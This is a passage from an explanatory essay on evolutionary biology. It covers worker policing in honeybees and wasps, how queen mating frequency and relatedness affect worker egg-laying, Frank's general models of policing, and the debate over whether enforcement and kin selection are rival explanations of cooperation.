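The contrast with *Melipona* is useful because both bees have singly mated queens. It suggests that punishment leads to restraint only when selfish individuals are punished more than others.

### Two opposite effects of multiple mating

In 1988, Andrew Bourke argued that multiple mating, by lowering relatedness, should make workers more selfish, so that more of them lay eggs, while Ratnieks argued that it should make workers police each other, so that fewer reproduce. In the 2004 models, they can both be right, because multiple mating affects egg laying through both selfishness and policing.

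Lower relatedness directly favors egg laying by workers. When a queen mates with ten males instead of one, relatedness between her workers falls from 0.75 to 0.3. A worker then gains more by replacing nephews with sons, and loses less genetically when the colony raises fewer young. Without policing, the expected share of workers that lay eggs rises from 14% to 54%.

Multiple mating indirectly strengthens restraint. The queen's ten matings make workers more closely related to brothers than to nephews, which favours policing. Policing removes most of the benefit of laying, so selection favours workers who do not lay. In the honeybee, this indirect effect seems to far outweigh the direct one, since fewer than one worker in a thousand lays.

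Relatedness still directly affects egg laying when workers police. If police in the model honeybee colony destroyed 99.75% of worker-laid eggs, no workers should lay if they were all full sisters, but about 23% should if they had ten fathers between them. Multiple mating therefore reduces laying only by making policing stricter, and increases it if policing stays the same.

Workers are therefore most likely to refrain from laying when they are closely related and policing is strict. Hornets nearly meet both conditions, since their queens mate about once and their workers police each other despite being closely related. Whatever benefit maintains policing in hornets, their high relatedness makes it easier for policing to stop workers from laying.

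The claim that low relatedness explains honeybee cooperation is ambiguous, because relatedness affects policing and laying differently. Low relatedness may explain why honeybee workers police, but it also gives each worker more reason to lay, and she refrains in spite of it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers use the term "enforced altruism" for the restraint that selection favours under policing. Relatedness directly determines how much voluntary altruism there would be, and its effect on policing adds the enforcement.

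### Whether single mating favours voluntary sterility

Workers in some ants, including fire ants (*Solenopsis*) and *Pheidole*, have lost their ovaries. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks suggest that this sterility could be the end point of acquiescence. They add that nobody knows whether these ants' ancestors policed, so sterility might instead have evolved voluntarily. If it did, the direct route implies that single mating should have helped.

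Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015) challenged that expectation in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*. They modelled the spread of an allele that makes workers sterile in a population where workers otherwise lay male eggs and nobody's behaviour depends on policing. Whether the allele spreads depends on the colony's output and the queen's share of the males, both of which can change with the proportion of sterile workers.

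For a recessive allele, which makes only workers with two copies sterile, they found that it spreads under single mating if

output with half the workers sterile / output with none sterile > (6 + 2p)/(5 + 3p),

where *p* is the queen's share of the males before the allele appears. If she produces 20% of them, output must rise by more than 14%. If she produces none, it must rise by more than 20%.

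The number of times a queen mates determines which points on the output curve affect whether worker sterility spreads. Depending on the curve's shape, sterility could spread under single mating only, double mating only, both or neither. Olejarz and colleagues therefore found no consistent advantage for single mating.

Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, traced this result to the assumption that the allele makes every worker with two copies completely sterile. A rare recessive allele has an effect only where a queen carrying one copy has mated with a male who also carries it. If he is her only mate, half the workers are sterile. If she has a second mate without the allele, a quarter are sterile. If colonies do well with a quarter of their workers sterile but badly with half, selection favours the allele only under double mating, because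 of the number of sterile workers rather than their relatedness.

Davies and Gardner let alleles have partial effects, so that a worker with the relevant genes might have a 50% chance of being sterile. Such an allele can make a quarter of a colony's workers sterile under single mating as well as double mating. Single mating can then produce every proportion of sterile workers that double mating can, and the workers' sacrifice benefits closer relatives than it would under double mating. When only recessive alleles could arise, an altruistic sterility allele could spread under double mating only if some such allele could also spread under single mating. There were exceptions when only dominant alleles could arise, but none when both kinds could.

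To check this, they generated 100,000 pairs of curves, one for output and one for the queen's share of the males, and tested alleles of various strengths on each pair. With the most irregular output curves, some sterility allele could spread under both single and double mating in 55,841 cases, and only under single mating in 10,304. No sterility allele could spread under either in the remaining 33,855 cases, so there were none in which sterility could spread only under double mating.

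They also asked how many sterile workers selection would favour in the long run, not just whether the first allele could spread. In one example, each additional sterile worker raises output, but by less than the one before. Selection then favours sterility in 69% of workers if queens mate once, 58% if they mate twice, 52% if three times and 48% if four times. In simulations, populations settled near these values even when single mutations had large effects.

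This answers the general challenge, but does not make the 2015 calculations wrong. Davies and Gardner agree that if every available allele causes complete sterility, double mating can sometimes favour sterility more than single mating does. Their result depends on a reasonable range of alleles being available. That seems the safer assumption over a long period, because otherwise a single allele of fixed strength would determine the outcome.

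Their conclusion also applies only to altruistic sterility, which benefits other members of the colony. The result can reverse when a worker's sterility reduces the number of sons other workers have or lowers the colony's output. Davies and Gardner call this spiteful sterility and compare it to worker policing, which single mating inhibits. In 100,000 corresponding trials in which a sterile worker reduced other workers' reproduction, sterility could spread only under double mating in 1,840 and only under single mating in 3,738.

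Single mating therefore favours voluntary restraint while removing one reason to police, which matches the two routes in the honeybee. The queenless colonies in the 2006 study come closest to testing voluntary restraint directly, and more closely related workers did lay less in them. But these colonies come from the same small group of species, and the harm done by laying workers probably varies among them. When Davies and Gardner simulated a survey of 60 species with different fitness losses and gains from sterility, single mating was associated with more sterility overall, but the results varied widely. A sample of ten species could easily be misleading about the strength of the effect.

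## Why low relatedness can favour policing in groups of any kind

Without policing, less closely related workers should lay more eggs and do less work, so low relatedness increases the damage that policing could prevent. Frank (1995) built a general model on this idea in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*. The model does not require queens, workers or haplodiploidy. Frank (1996) explained it more fully in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, because letters from readers had shown some confusion about it.

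In *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019), an interview for Reflections on Papers Past, Frank said that biologists in the 1980s knew that close kinship could hold a group together, but also that some cohesive groups were genetically mixed. The first cells, for example, must have combined different kinds of replicating molecule. To make the problem as simple as possible, Frank imagined a group of replicators competing for a fixed local resource.

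### Competition without policing

Each member of a group has a level of competitiveness, *z*, and the group's average is *Z*. A member's share of the group's resources is proportional to *z*/*Z*, so more competitive members get more. But competition also damages the group, for example when animals overgraze a pasture or destroy one another's eggs, and reduces its output to 1 − *Z*. A member's fitness is its share multiplied by the group's output:

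w = (z/Z)(1 − Z).

Here, relatedness, *r*, is an individual's relatedness to its whole group, including itself, on a scale where its relatedness to itself is 1. It measures how much the group's average changes with the individual's own genes. If a mutation raises one member's competitiveness by 0.01 and *r* is 0.25, the group's average rises by 0.0025, because some of the other members carry the mutation too. *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011), a later restatement of the model, describes *r* as a correlation in behaviour that need not come from kinship.

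Suppose that a mutation makes its carriers more competitive by a small amount, *δ*.

- A carrier's share grows by a fraction *δ*/*z*, but the group's average also rises by *rδ*, which takes back *rδ*/*z*. The carrier's net gain is (1 − *r*)*δ*/*z*.
- The group's output falls by *rδ*, which is a fraction *rδ*/(1 − *z*) of what it was.

The gain and the loss are equal when

z* = 1 − r.

Members of a group of clones do not compete, and the group has the highest possible output. In a group with a relatedness of *r* = 0.25, competitiveness settles at *z*\* = 0.75 and output is only a quarter of the maximum. Once competitiveness has settled, each member's fitness is 1 − *z*\*, which equals *r*.

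### When policing spreads

Frank then gives each individual a second trait, policing, which suppresses competition throughout its group. Its fitness becomes

w = [A − ca + (1 − A)z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)Z].

- *a* is the individual's own investment in policing, and *A* is the average in its group. (In Frank's model of egg replacement, *a* had a different meaning.)
- *c* is the cost to an individual of each unit of policing.

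The first bracket is the individual's share. Members divide a proportion *A* of the resources equally and compete for the rest, and each member's own policing reduces its share. The second bracket is the group's output, which competition now reduces only to the extent that policing fails to suppress it.

In a population without policing, competitiveness is 1 − *r* and everyone's fitness is *r*. If a rare mutant invests a small amount *a* in policing, its group's average rises to *ra*, and its fitness is

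(1 − ca)[1 − (1 − ra)(1 − r)] ≈ r + r(1 − r)a − cra.

The approximation leaves out a term in *a*², which is negligible when *a* is small. The gain is r(1 − r)a, because competition destroys 1 − *r* of the group's potential output and policing prevents a fraction *ra* of that damage. The cost is *cra*, because policing takes a fraction *ca* of a fitness that is only *r* to begin with. Dividing both by *ra* gives the condition for policing to spread:

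r < 1 − c.

Policing spreads when relatedness, *r*, is below 0.9 if the cost, *c*, is 0.1, and below 0.5 if *c* is 0.5. A mutation with a large effect needs somewhat lower relatedness to spread. When *c* is 0.25, for example, a mutant that polices fully from the start spreads only if *r* is below 0.67, compared with 0.75 for a mutation with a small effect.

Once policing starts to spread, selection keeps increasing it until it suppresses nearly all competition. Every member's fitness is then about 1 − *c*, compared with *r* before. In a group with a relatedness of 0.25 and a cost of 0.1, fitness rises from 0.25 to 0.9. Closely related groups gain much less because their members already restrain themselves, and a high enough cost cancels the gain.

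### Policing among strangers

Low relatedness can favour policing even though the gain from policing, *r*(1 − *r*)*a*, would disappear if *r* were zero. In this model *r* cannot be zero, because every individual is part of its own group. In a group of *N* unrelated members, each contributes 1/*N* to the average, so *r* is 1/*N*. Relatives in the group raise *r* further.

A group of ten strangers therefore has an *r* of 0.1. Without policing, their competitiveness settles at 0.9 and each gets a tenth of what it would get in a group without competition. An individual that polices bears the whole cost itself and gets back a tenth of the benefit, yet policing spreads at any cost below 0.9. None of that benefit goes to kin, but the equation counts a benefit that returns to the individual the same as one that goes to its relatives, so the condition *r* < 1 − *c* does not by itself show that kin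 selection is responsible.

### Why policing need not produce restraint

As policing becomes complete in this model, competitiveness rises instead of falling, and approaches

(1 − r)/[r(1 − c)].

With a relatedness of 0.25 and a cost of 0.1, competitiveness rises from 0.75 to about 3.3. This does no harm as long as policing suppresses its effects, but the group could not survive such competition if policing stopped. Frank compares this competitiveness to the high internal pressure of a deep-sea fish, which bursts when brought to the surface.

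Competitiveness rises this far because competing does not directly reduce the competitor's fitness. Frank's 1996 paper adds a direct fitness penalty, *d*, for each unit of competitiveness. As policing increases from zero, individuals often compete harder because part of their effort goes into evading it. When policing becomes strict, most of the effort is wasted and competitiveness tends to decline.

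Policing may also require the individuals it restrains to respond to it. Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, modelled plasmids, small DNA molecules that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosomes. A plasmid that copies itself faster increases its share of the plasmids in its cell, but too many copies burden the cell. In the model, stable restraint requires two traits to evolve together: policing, in which plasmids make substances that inhibit copying, and obedience, which is how strongly a plasmid responds to those substances.

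Frank also asked who polices when some individuals have more resources than others. In his 1996 model, small differences in resources lead to large differences in policing. In one example with a policing cost of 0.1, half the group has 7.5% more resources than average and the other half has 7.5% less. The richer members invest twice the average amount in policing and the poorer members invest nothing. Everyone ends up with the same fitness, because the richer members use their whole advantage on policing.

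### Whether the model makes policing too cheap

In Frank's condition, policing reduces an individual's fitness by *cr*, so the loss shrinks as relatedness falls. At a relatedness of 0.05 and a *c* of 0.1, an individual that polices fully gives up only 0.005 units of fitness, because competition has already made its fitness so low. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, criticised this assumption. When they removed it, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

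A simplified calculation shows why. If policing costs a fixed amount *ca*, however badly the group is doing, the condition changes from r(1 − r) > cr to

r(1 − r) > c.

The left-hand side is largest when *r* is 0.5 and falls towards zero on either side. If *c* is 0.1, policing spreads only when relatedness is between about 0.11 and 0.89. Above that range there is too little competition to suppress, and below it too little of the benefit returns to the individual and its relatives. If *c* is above 0.25, policing cannot spread at any relatedness. These figures illustrate the objection and do not come from El Mouden and colleagues' model.

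The choice of cost matters most in large groups of strangers.

| Unrelated members in the group | Relatedness to the group (r) | Policing spreads if c is below (cost shrinks with fitness) | Policing spreads if c is below (fixed cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Policing spreads more easily in a larger group if it has the cost Frank assumed, but its spread becomes almost impossible there if the cost is fixed. El Mouden and colleagues also found that large groups disfavour policing.

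Which assumption about the loss from policing is more realistic depends on what the police give up. An animal that spends a tenth of its time on policing loses a tenth of the offspring it would otherwise have produced, which is a smaller loss in a failing group. An animal that uses up body reserves may lose the same number of offspring however well the group is doing. Frank's result is most likely to hold where policing takes time or effort whose value depends on the group's success.

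El Mouden and colleagues questioned two other assumptions. In Frank's equation, complete policing restores the group's output to its maximum, however competitive the members are. El Mouden's team found that complete policing cannot evolve if policing recovers only part of the output lost to competition. This is probably because competitors would gain nothing under complete policing and still harm their own group, so competitiveness would fall until there was too little left to make policing worthwhile.

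Frank's model also leaves out what happens to the extra offspring of a successful group. If they stay nearby and compete with one another for space, the group's success comes partly at the expense of relatives. El Mouden and colleagues found that this competition makes policing less likely to evolve. They also found that selection maintains policing more readily than it allows policing to invade, so a species may keep policing under conditions where policing would not have evolved.

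### Two effects of relatedness on policing

In *The evolution of competition and policing* (2007), Brandvain and Wade showed that relatedness is only partly the obstacle to policing that Frank's condition suggests. They used Frank's fitness equation but followed individual alleles in families of full siblings (relatedness 0.5) and half siblings (0.25), in a species where both sexes have two parents.

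Selection on policing acts both within families and between them. Within a family, selection opposes policing whenever it lowers the police's own fitness, because they then do worse than the siblings who leave the work to them. Families with more police are usually more productive, so selection between families generally favours policing. Full-sibling families differ more from one another in how many police they contain, which makes selection between them about twice as strong.

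When competitiveness is the same in both kinds of family, higher relatedness therefore usually helps policing spread. In Frank's equation, a small amount of policing spreads if *c* is below rz/(1 − z), which gives the following limits on *c*.

| Competitiveness | Highest cost, full siblings (r = 0.5) | Highest cost, half siblings (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in both kinds of family | 0.75 | 0.375 |
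| At the level that evolves without policing (0.5 and 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If full and half siblings were equally competitive, full siblings could bear twice the cost of policing that half siblings could. But half siblings evolve to compete more, which makes policing valuable enough to them to outweigh their lower relatedness. The limits in the last row are those Brandvain and Wade found for a rare allele with a small effect, and they match Frank's condition, r < 1 − c.

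Low relatedness favours policing only indirectly, by making individuals more competitive. If something else, such as a lack of opportunities to cheat, keeps competitiveness low in a group of distant relatives, their low relatedness makes it harder for policing to evolve. Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing evolves through kin selection, as altruism does. That follows for their sibling families, where the benefits go to kin, but not for Frank's groups of strangers.

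They also doubt that real populations reach the end point of Frank's model. For many combinations of competitiveness and policing, alleles for more and less of a trait can coexist stably, so a population may keep both police and individuals who never police. New mutations can move it towards Frank's end point, but only if the right ones arise in the right order. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadruples the time. Species with similar relatedness may therefore differ for a very long time in how much they police.

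### Punishment without an immediate benefit

Policing in these models helps the group immediately. Punishment, as biologists often use the term, harms a selfish individual and, to some extent, the punisher, with no immediate benefit to anyone. Andy Gardner and Stuart West modelled punishment in *Cooperation and punishment, especially in humans* (2004) and found that relatedness directly disfavours it, because a punisher among close relatives harms its own kin.

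In their model, punishment can evolve if individuals who punish more also receive more cooperation, for example because others can tell who is likely to punish and so cooperate more with those individuals. In 2003 Frank modelled another way punishment can evolve, in which cooperative individuals give up some fitness to expel or kill selfish ones and then live in a more cooperative group. In both cases the punisher benefits only later, through a change in who is in the group or in how its members behave.

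Egg eating is closer to policing in this respect, because it removes the egg whether or not the layer changes her behaviour. Attacking laying workers is closer to punishment if it helps the colony only by making them stop laying.

### A test on Swiss cantons

Because Frank's model does not depend on insect genetics, it can in principle apply to people. In *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, Kümmerli (2011) compared the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run their own police forces under a common criminal code. He used recorded crimes per person as a measure of selfishness and police spending per person as a measure of policing. In place of relatedness, he used an index of similarity that was higher in cantons with fewer inhabitants and a smaller proportion of foreigners.

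The differences between cantons are large. Geneva, where 39% of the inhabitants were foreigners, recorded about 141 crimes per 1,000 people in 2009 and had spent about 790 francs per person on police the year before. Appenzell Innerrhoden, the smallest canton, had 10% foreigners, 27 crimes per 1,000 people and a police budget of about 240 francs per person.

Across all the cantons, those with higher similarity had less crime once Kümmerli controlled for police spending (a correlation of −0.81 in 2009). They also spent less on police (−0.54). Cantons that spent more on police had more crime (+0.70), contrary to the prediction that policing reduces selfishness. But high crime may lead cantons to spend more, so Kümmerli compared changes between 2005 and 2007 and found crime tended to fall where spending rose (−0.44).

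This is weak evidence for Frank's mechanism, although Kümmerli considers it full support for the theory. The index measures the size of a canton's population and its share of foreigners, and people in small cantons are not close kin in any sense that matters to the model. Kümmerli suggests that people may respond to similarity as an old cue of kinship, or that people in small communities meet the same people more often and care more about their reputations. Cities also attract commuters and visitors, who can raise both crime and police spending per inhabitant. Any theory in which governments hire more police where there is more crime would predict much the same pattern. Kümmerli acknowledges that correlations cannot establish the cause and proposes laboratory experiments that vary similarity directly.

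### How this differs from policing in the honeybee

In the standard explanation of honeybee policing, low relatedness matters because it makes workers more closely related to brothers than to nephews, so policing can spread even if the colony rears no more young than before. In Frank's general model, by contrast, group members don't favour one member's offspring over another's, and policing spreads because it makes the group more productive. Frank drew this distinction in the 2003 review.

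Both mechanisms favour policing when a single queen mates with many males, so an association between multiple mating and policing cannot show which is at work. Their predictions differ when several unrelated queens, each mated once, share a nest. Workers there have no reason to prefer the queens' sons over other workers' sons, but their low relatedness should make them more selfish. Policing that reduced the damage could therefore spread in Frank's model but not under the honeybee explanation. In species where males have fathers, a queen's mating with more males weakens a helper's preference for siblings over nephews and nieces but still increases selfishness.

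Hornets fit the general model better than they fit the honeybee explanation. Relatedness between hornet workers is about 0.7, at which policing could spread in Frank's model if its cost were below 0.3. Clonal ants fit the model badly, because at the relatedness of 0.99 found in *Cerapachys biroi*, it predicts almost no competition, and policing would have to cost less than 0.01 to spread. The model also assumes that selection adjusts competitiveness, so it cannot explain attacks on workers whose ovaries become active at the wrong time by accident.

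The general model also assumes that policing prevents damage directly, but eating an egg prevents only part of it. The colony recovers the cell and some of the food, but not the work the layer neglected while producing the egg. In the honeybee model of the previous section, most of that labour stays lost until policing is almost perfect. Reduced damage is therefore a doubtful explanation of how egg eating began in honeybees. The preference for brothers over nephews does not have this problem, because a policing worker gains each time a brother replaces a nephew, even if no layer ever goes back to work.

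## In what sense enforcement and kin selection are rivals

Two papers from 2004 described the relation between policing and kin selection in opposite ways. Wenseleers and colleagues wrote in the abstract of *When Resistance Is Useless* that kinship can favour cooperation and that, "alternatively", policing can enforce it. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* called the theory of worker policing "an extension of kin selection theory". Both descriptions can be right, because policing might replace kinship as the reason most workers lay no eggs, while kinship remains the reason workers eat the eggs others lay. Whether relatedness or policing better predicts how many workers lay in different species is a separate question.

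### Enforcement between partners that are not kin

Frank made a bold claim for enforcement in the 2003 review, calling repression of competition the "second major force" in the evolution of cooperation, beside kin selection. If the members of a group cannot gain at one another's expense, each can do better only by making the whole group more productive. This is true even if they are unrelated.

Frank's leading example is meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Humans and most other animals have two copies of each chromosome, and each copy normally has an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm. With equal chances, a chromosome can leave more copies only if the animal has more offspring. Some chromosomes, however, enter more than half of the eggs or sperm, often carrying harmful genes. Genes elsewhere in the genome gain by suppressing these chromosomes, because they then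 end up in fewer offspring that carry the harmful genes. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament that stops a few members from profiting at the expense of the rest.

Partnerships between species provide the best evidence that enforcement can work without kinship. Soybeans and other legumes feed bacteria in their root nodules and receive usable nitrogen in return. Some bacteria take the food without supplying nitrogen, and legumes cut off resources to the nodules that contain them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also describe cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes bite off mucus instead. The larger fish chase cleaners that do this, and the cleaners then take less mucus.

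*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) gives the even more striking example of the bobtail squid, which has a light organ containing luminous bacteria, *Vibrio fischeri*, that help it hunt and hide. Squid do not inherit these bacteria from their parents, so each generation has to acquire them. The squid nevertheless keeps out most other species and produces enzymes that harm bacteria that give no light. Ågren and colleagues conclude that enforcement alone can make partners as cooperative as the parts of a single organism.

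Some fig wasps lay their eggs in figs without pollinating them, and the trees can abort the fruits that hold these wasps' larvae. In fig species that abort such fruits more readily, more of the wasps pollinate. Kinship between tree and wasp cannot contribute to this pattern. Wenseleers and Ratnieks found a similar pattern in the honeybee and nine wasp species, where fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing.

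These examples show that enforcement does not always need kinship, but not that insect policing works without it. A squid or a legume gains directly when its bacteria cooperate. A honeybee worker who eats an egg usually has no young of her own, so she can gain only through her relatives. Ratnieks and Wenseleers make the same distinction and add that coercion between species often makes the partners' shares fairer, whereas in insect colonies it typically makes reproduction less equal.

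Kinship can also matter within one side of a partnership. A legume that cuts off a nodule affects all the bacteria inside it. If a nodule held several unrelated strains, one that supplied no nitrogen could live on the food the plant provided in return for the others' nitrogen, so the sanction should work best when the bacteria in each nodule are close kin. Frank describes a related possibility, in which a host limits how many strains of a microbe mix inside it. The microbes become more closely related and, over many generations, evolve to compete less. The host's enforcement then works by strengthening kin selection among the microbes. Because the microbes evolve this restraint slowly, limiting the mixture must also have some quicker benefit, such as keeping out parasites, or groups of hosts that do it must outcompete other groups.

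### Whether enforcement can replace kinship as a reason not to lay

Enforcement and kinship compete as explanations of why honeybee workers refrain from laying. The simple model described earlier implies that 54% of them would lay if nobody policed, but fewer than one in a thousand does. Ratnieks and Wenseleers attribute most of the difference to coercion. They think insect societies would still function without it, because kinship would be enough to make most individuals altruistic. By their own figures, though, 46% of honeybee workers would refrain.

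Even enforced restraint depends on kinship, because policing reduces what a worker gives up by not laying but seldom reduces it to zero. Suppose that every egg a worker lays would become an adult son if nobody ate it. Without policing, her work must add more than two brothers for each egg she forgoes. If police eat 99 of every 100 eggs, each egg she forgoes loses her only a hundredth of a son, so her work must add more than one brother for every 50 eggs. But if she were unrelated to the young she helped to rear, rearing more of them could not make up for even that small loss.

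Ratnieks and Wenseleers therefore treat coercion as part of inclusive fitness theory. Coercion changes the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule, but relatedness remains part of the rule. In *Kin selection is the key to altruism*, Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks accept that manipulation contributes to the sterility of insect workers, but argue that behaviour resulting entirely from manipulation is not an altruistic adaptation. A host that feeds a parasite, for instance, has not evolved to help it.

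The legume example cannot settle the question for insects. A bacterium that supplies nitrogen gets more food and can reproduce more, so sanctions make cooperation directly beneficial to it. A honeybee worker who refrains from laying usually has no offspring. Policing can make laying nearly worthless to her, but she can still benefit genetically from her work only if her relatives reproduce.

Egg eating also doesn't explain why workers work, because a worker who neither laid eggs nor foraged would have no eggs for policing workers to eat. Some animals do enforce work. For example, naked mole-rat queens shove other members of the colony, and breeding male superb fairy-wrens punish helpers that researchers have prevented from helping. Unless something similar happens in honeybees, policing can explain why a worker doesn't lay eggs, but kinship has to explain why she works.

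Enforcement and kin selection have competed more directly as explanations of why the cells of an animal's body cooperate. Leo Buss argued in 1987 that mutations create competing lines of cells, each of which would gain by getting into the eggs or sperm, and that animals prevent this partly by setting aside their reproductive cells early in development. John Maynard Smith replied in 1988 that an animal grows from a single cell, so its cells are almost perfectly related and would gain little by competing. The disagreement was largely about how often mutations make the cells of one body differ.

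Ågren and colleagues review evidence that both explanations are partly right. Organisms that cannot live as single cells have evolved only where the cells in a group were clones, but animals still need many defences against cancer. Humans have one copy of a gene that helps damaged cells kill themselves. Elephants have several, and they die of cancer less often than humans despite being larger. A cell that kills itself cannot benefit directly, so this kind of enforcement can evolve only through kin selection.

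### Why workers police one another

Enforcement cannot explain policing in place of kin selection, because policing is itself the enforcement that needs explaining. Frank accepts this in his review, which states that costly policing spreads only when the benefits of a more successful group return to the police and their kin.

The honeybee is a poor example of Frank's second force, because egg eating can spread among honeybees without making their colonies more productive. Frank noted in 2003 that nobody had shown that policed workers redirect effort from laying eggs to helping the colony. The models and comparisons that Wenseleers, Ratnieks and others published over the next three years made this redirection much more plausible. But they concern how policing affects the workers whose eggs are eaten, and don't change the explanation for why the eggs are eaten.

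Ågren and colleagues say that enforcement evolves because it benefits the enforcer directly or benefits its relatives. In this sense, they write, kin selection and enforcement are "not independent explanations for cooperation". In their models, a shared interest that is too weak to produce much cooperation by itself can still favour enforcement. One model describes molecules that copy themselves and share a cell. Their common interest in the cell's survival does little to stop them from competing, but it favours the evolution of enforcement, which then allows much more cooperation.

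Something similar seems to be true of honeybees, where kin selection is too weak to keep nearly all workers from laying eggs but can still make them police each other's eggs. The main exception among insects is a worker who eats a rival's egg to make room for her own, as some bumblebees appear to do, because she benefits through her own son.

Olejarz and colleagues reject inclusive fitness theory, but their objection does not make policing an alternative to kin selection. They accept that natural selection can favour a gene because it helps copies of itself in other individuals to reproduce. They deny that biologists can usually divide the results into separate contributions by each worker and add these up as her inclusive fitness. They also quote the biologist Andrew Bourke's proposal that inclusive fitness remains valid as a concept even when it cannot be calculated, and ask what use such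 a concept would be. Because this dispute is about how to describe and calculate the process, a biologist could accept all their criticisms and still conclude that honeybee policing spreads because it helps relatives who carry the same genes.

A more radical criticism does conflict with the standard account of policing. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in 2010 that workers are not independent agents. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015) quotes them as calling workers "'robots' that are built by the queen" and claiming that selection acts only on the colony as an extension of her. If workers simply served the queen's genes, they should eat one another's eggs however often she had mated, because she is always more closely related to her sons than to her grandsons. But in the 2006 comparison, workers policed in only about a fifth of the species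 in which they were not more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons.

Nowak and colleagues include the genes in the queen's stored sperm among those that determine what workers do. But the queen's sons do not inherit those genes, which can reach the colony's males only through the workers' sons. In the genetic model by Olejarz, Nowak and colleagues, replacing a worker's son with a queen's son makes a policing allele from a worker's father less likely to be passed on. The colony therefore does not have a single genetic interest.

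### Which better predicts how many workers lay

Ågren and colleagues argue that kin selection and enforcement are nevertheless alternatives in one respect. Biologists who explain cooperation by kin selection typically leave enforcement out, so experiments and comparisons can test how much each contributes. The comparison of the honeybee with nine wasp species supports this view. In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective, but more did where workers were more closely related. On its own, the effectiveness of policing predicts laying better than relatedness does.

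That does not make policing the more fundamental cause, because multiple mating may reduce laying by leading workers to police. Comparing only species that police equally well would hide this effect of multiple mating and leave only its direct effect on laying. Multiple mating could then appear to increase laying even if its overall effect had been to make laying rare.

Relatedness alone does not explain policing, since hornet workers police effectively even though their relatedness does not favor it. To predict how many workers lay eggs, a biologist needs to know both how closely related the workers are and how strictly they are policed, whatever caused the policing.

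Ågren and colleagues also say that enforcement has "the greater reach" because it operates among both relatives and non-relatives. This is true, and it is a good reason to include enforcement in any general theory of cooperation. But it does little to show whether enforcement or kin selection matters more in a particular society, since a cause can operate in many kinds of group and still be unimportant in one of them.

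### Close kinship came before multiple mating

Honeybees provide limited evidence about cooperation without close kinship, because their queens began mating with many males only after specialised helpers had evolved. Mating records for 267 living species of ants, bees and wasps, placed on their family tree, indicate that queens mated with one male when societies with specialised helpers first arose. This holds for all eight independent origins with enough data. Effective mating numbers above two evolved later, and only in lineages whose workers had lost the ability to mate and so could no longer replace the queen or found colonies.

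*Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (Boomsma, 2009) argues that permanently sterile castes have arisen only in families whose parents mated for life. In such families, an individual is on average as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring (0.5). Selection then favours helping at home if it is even slightly more productive than breeding alone, provided that the advantage lasts.

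The honeybee's ancestors therefore had workers before they had many fathers per colony. Policing helped preserve cooperation that already existed, so the honeybee is not an example of enforcement creating a worker caste among distant relatives. In the vespine wasps, policing may be older than multiple mating, in which case it began among even more closely related workers.

Wilson and Bert Hölldobler had argued in 2005 that eusociality, the division of a society into breeders and helpers, did not need close kinship to begin. The *Harvard Gazette* (2005) quoted Wilson: "eusociality can originate when founding members of the primitive colonies have low relatedness". Their example was a carpenter bee whose females live in pairs, one as queen and the other as worker. The worker usually stays if she is unrelated to the queen and leaves if she is related.

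This argument is about how societies begin, so the discovery that modern honeybees police one another supports neither side. Foster and colleagues replied that unrelated ant and wasp queens do found nests together, but that each can benefit directly from doing so. A worker who gives up reproduction altogether gets no such direct benefit, and they point out that workers typically help relatives. They also note that Hamilton's rule can be met even when relatedness is low, as long as it is above zero and the benefit is large enough.

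In *Scientific American*'s *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Bourke says the mating records indicate that kin selection was an essential precondition for eusociality. Wilson objects that the records leave out many lineages that never became eusocial, and that multiple mating has explanations unrelated to kin selection. The first objection is reasonable. If solitary bees and wasps also usually mated once, single mating could have been present at the origin of insect societies without causing them. The second doesn't affect the order of events, because queens began mating with more males after their daughters had become helpers, whatever the reason.

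Enforcement might still have helped create the first workers. Richard Alexander proposed in 1974 that parents forced some of their offspring to help, for example by underfeeding them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence for this. Many bees and wasps with simple societies do coerce their workers, but some of those societies are tens of millions of years old, and much of the coercion makes sense only where there are already workers to control.

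They also argue that eusociality would be more common if it had begun with coercion, because a mother and her other offspring would all gain by forcing a daughter to help. The daughter would have no reason to resist as long as she reared full siblings as productively as she could her own young. This argument is suggestive at best, since solitary mothers may seldom have had any means of forcing their daughters to stay.

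### How broadly to define enforcement

How central enforcement seems to the evolution of cooperation depends partly on what counts as enforcement. For Ågren and colleagues, any behaviour counts if it evolved partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. They measure the selfishness that an individual experiences as

y(a) = β₁(a)z₁(a) + β₂(a)z₂(a) + …

- *a* is how much the individual invests in enforcement.
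- *z* is how selfishly each partner behaves.
- *β* is how much that partner's selfishness affects the individual.

An action enforces cooperation if more of it lowers *y*. Suppose a plant deals equally with four partners, three fully cooperative (*z* = 0) and one fully selfish (*z* = 1). Each has a *β* of 0.25, so *y* is 0.25. If the plant shifts its dealings towards the cooperative partners until the selfish partner's *β* is 0.05, *y* falls to 0.05, although no partner has changed its behaviour. Ågren and colleagues call this partner choice. The plant could also lower *y* by making the selfish partner less selfish, which they call partner manipulation.

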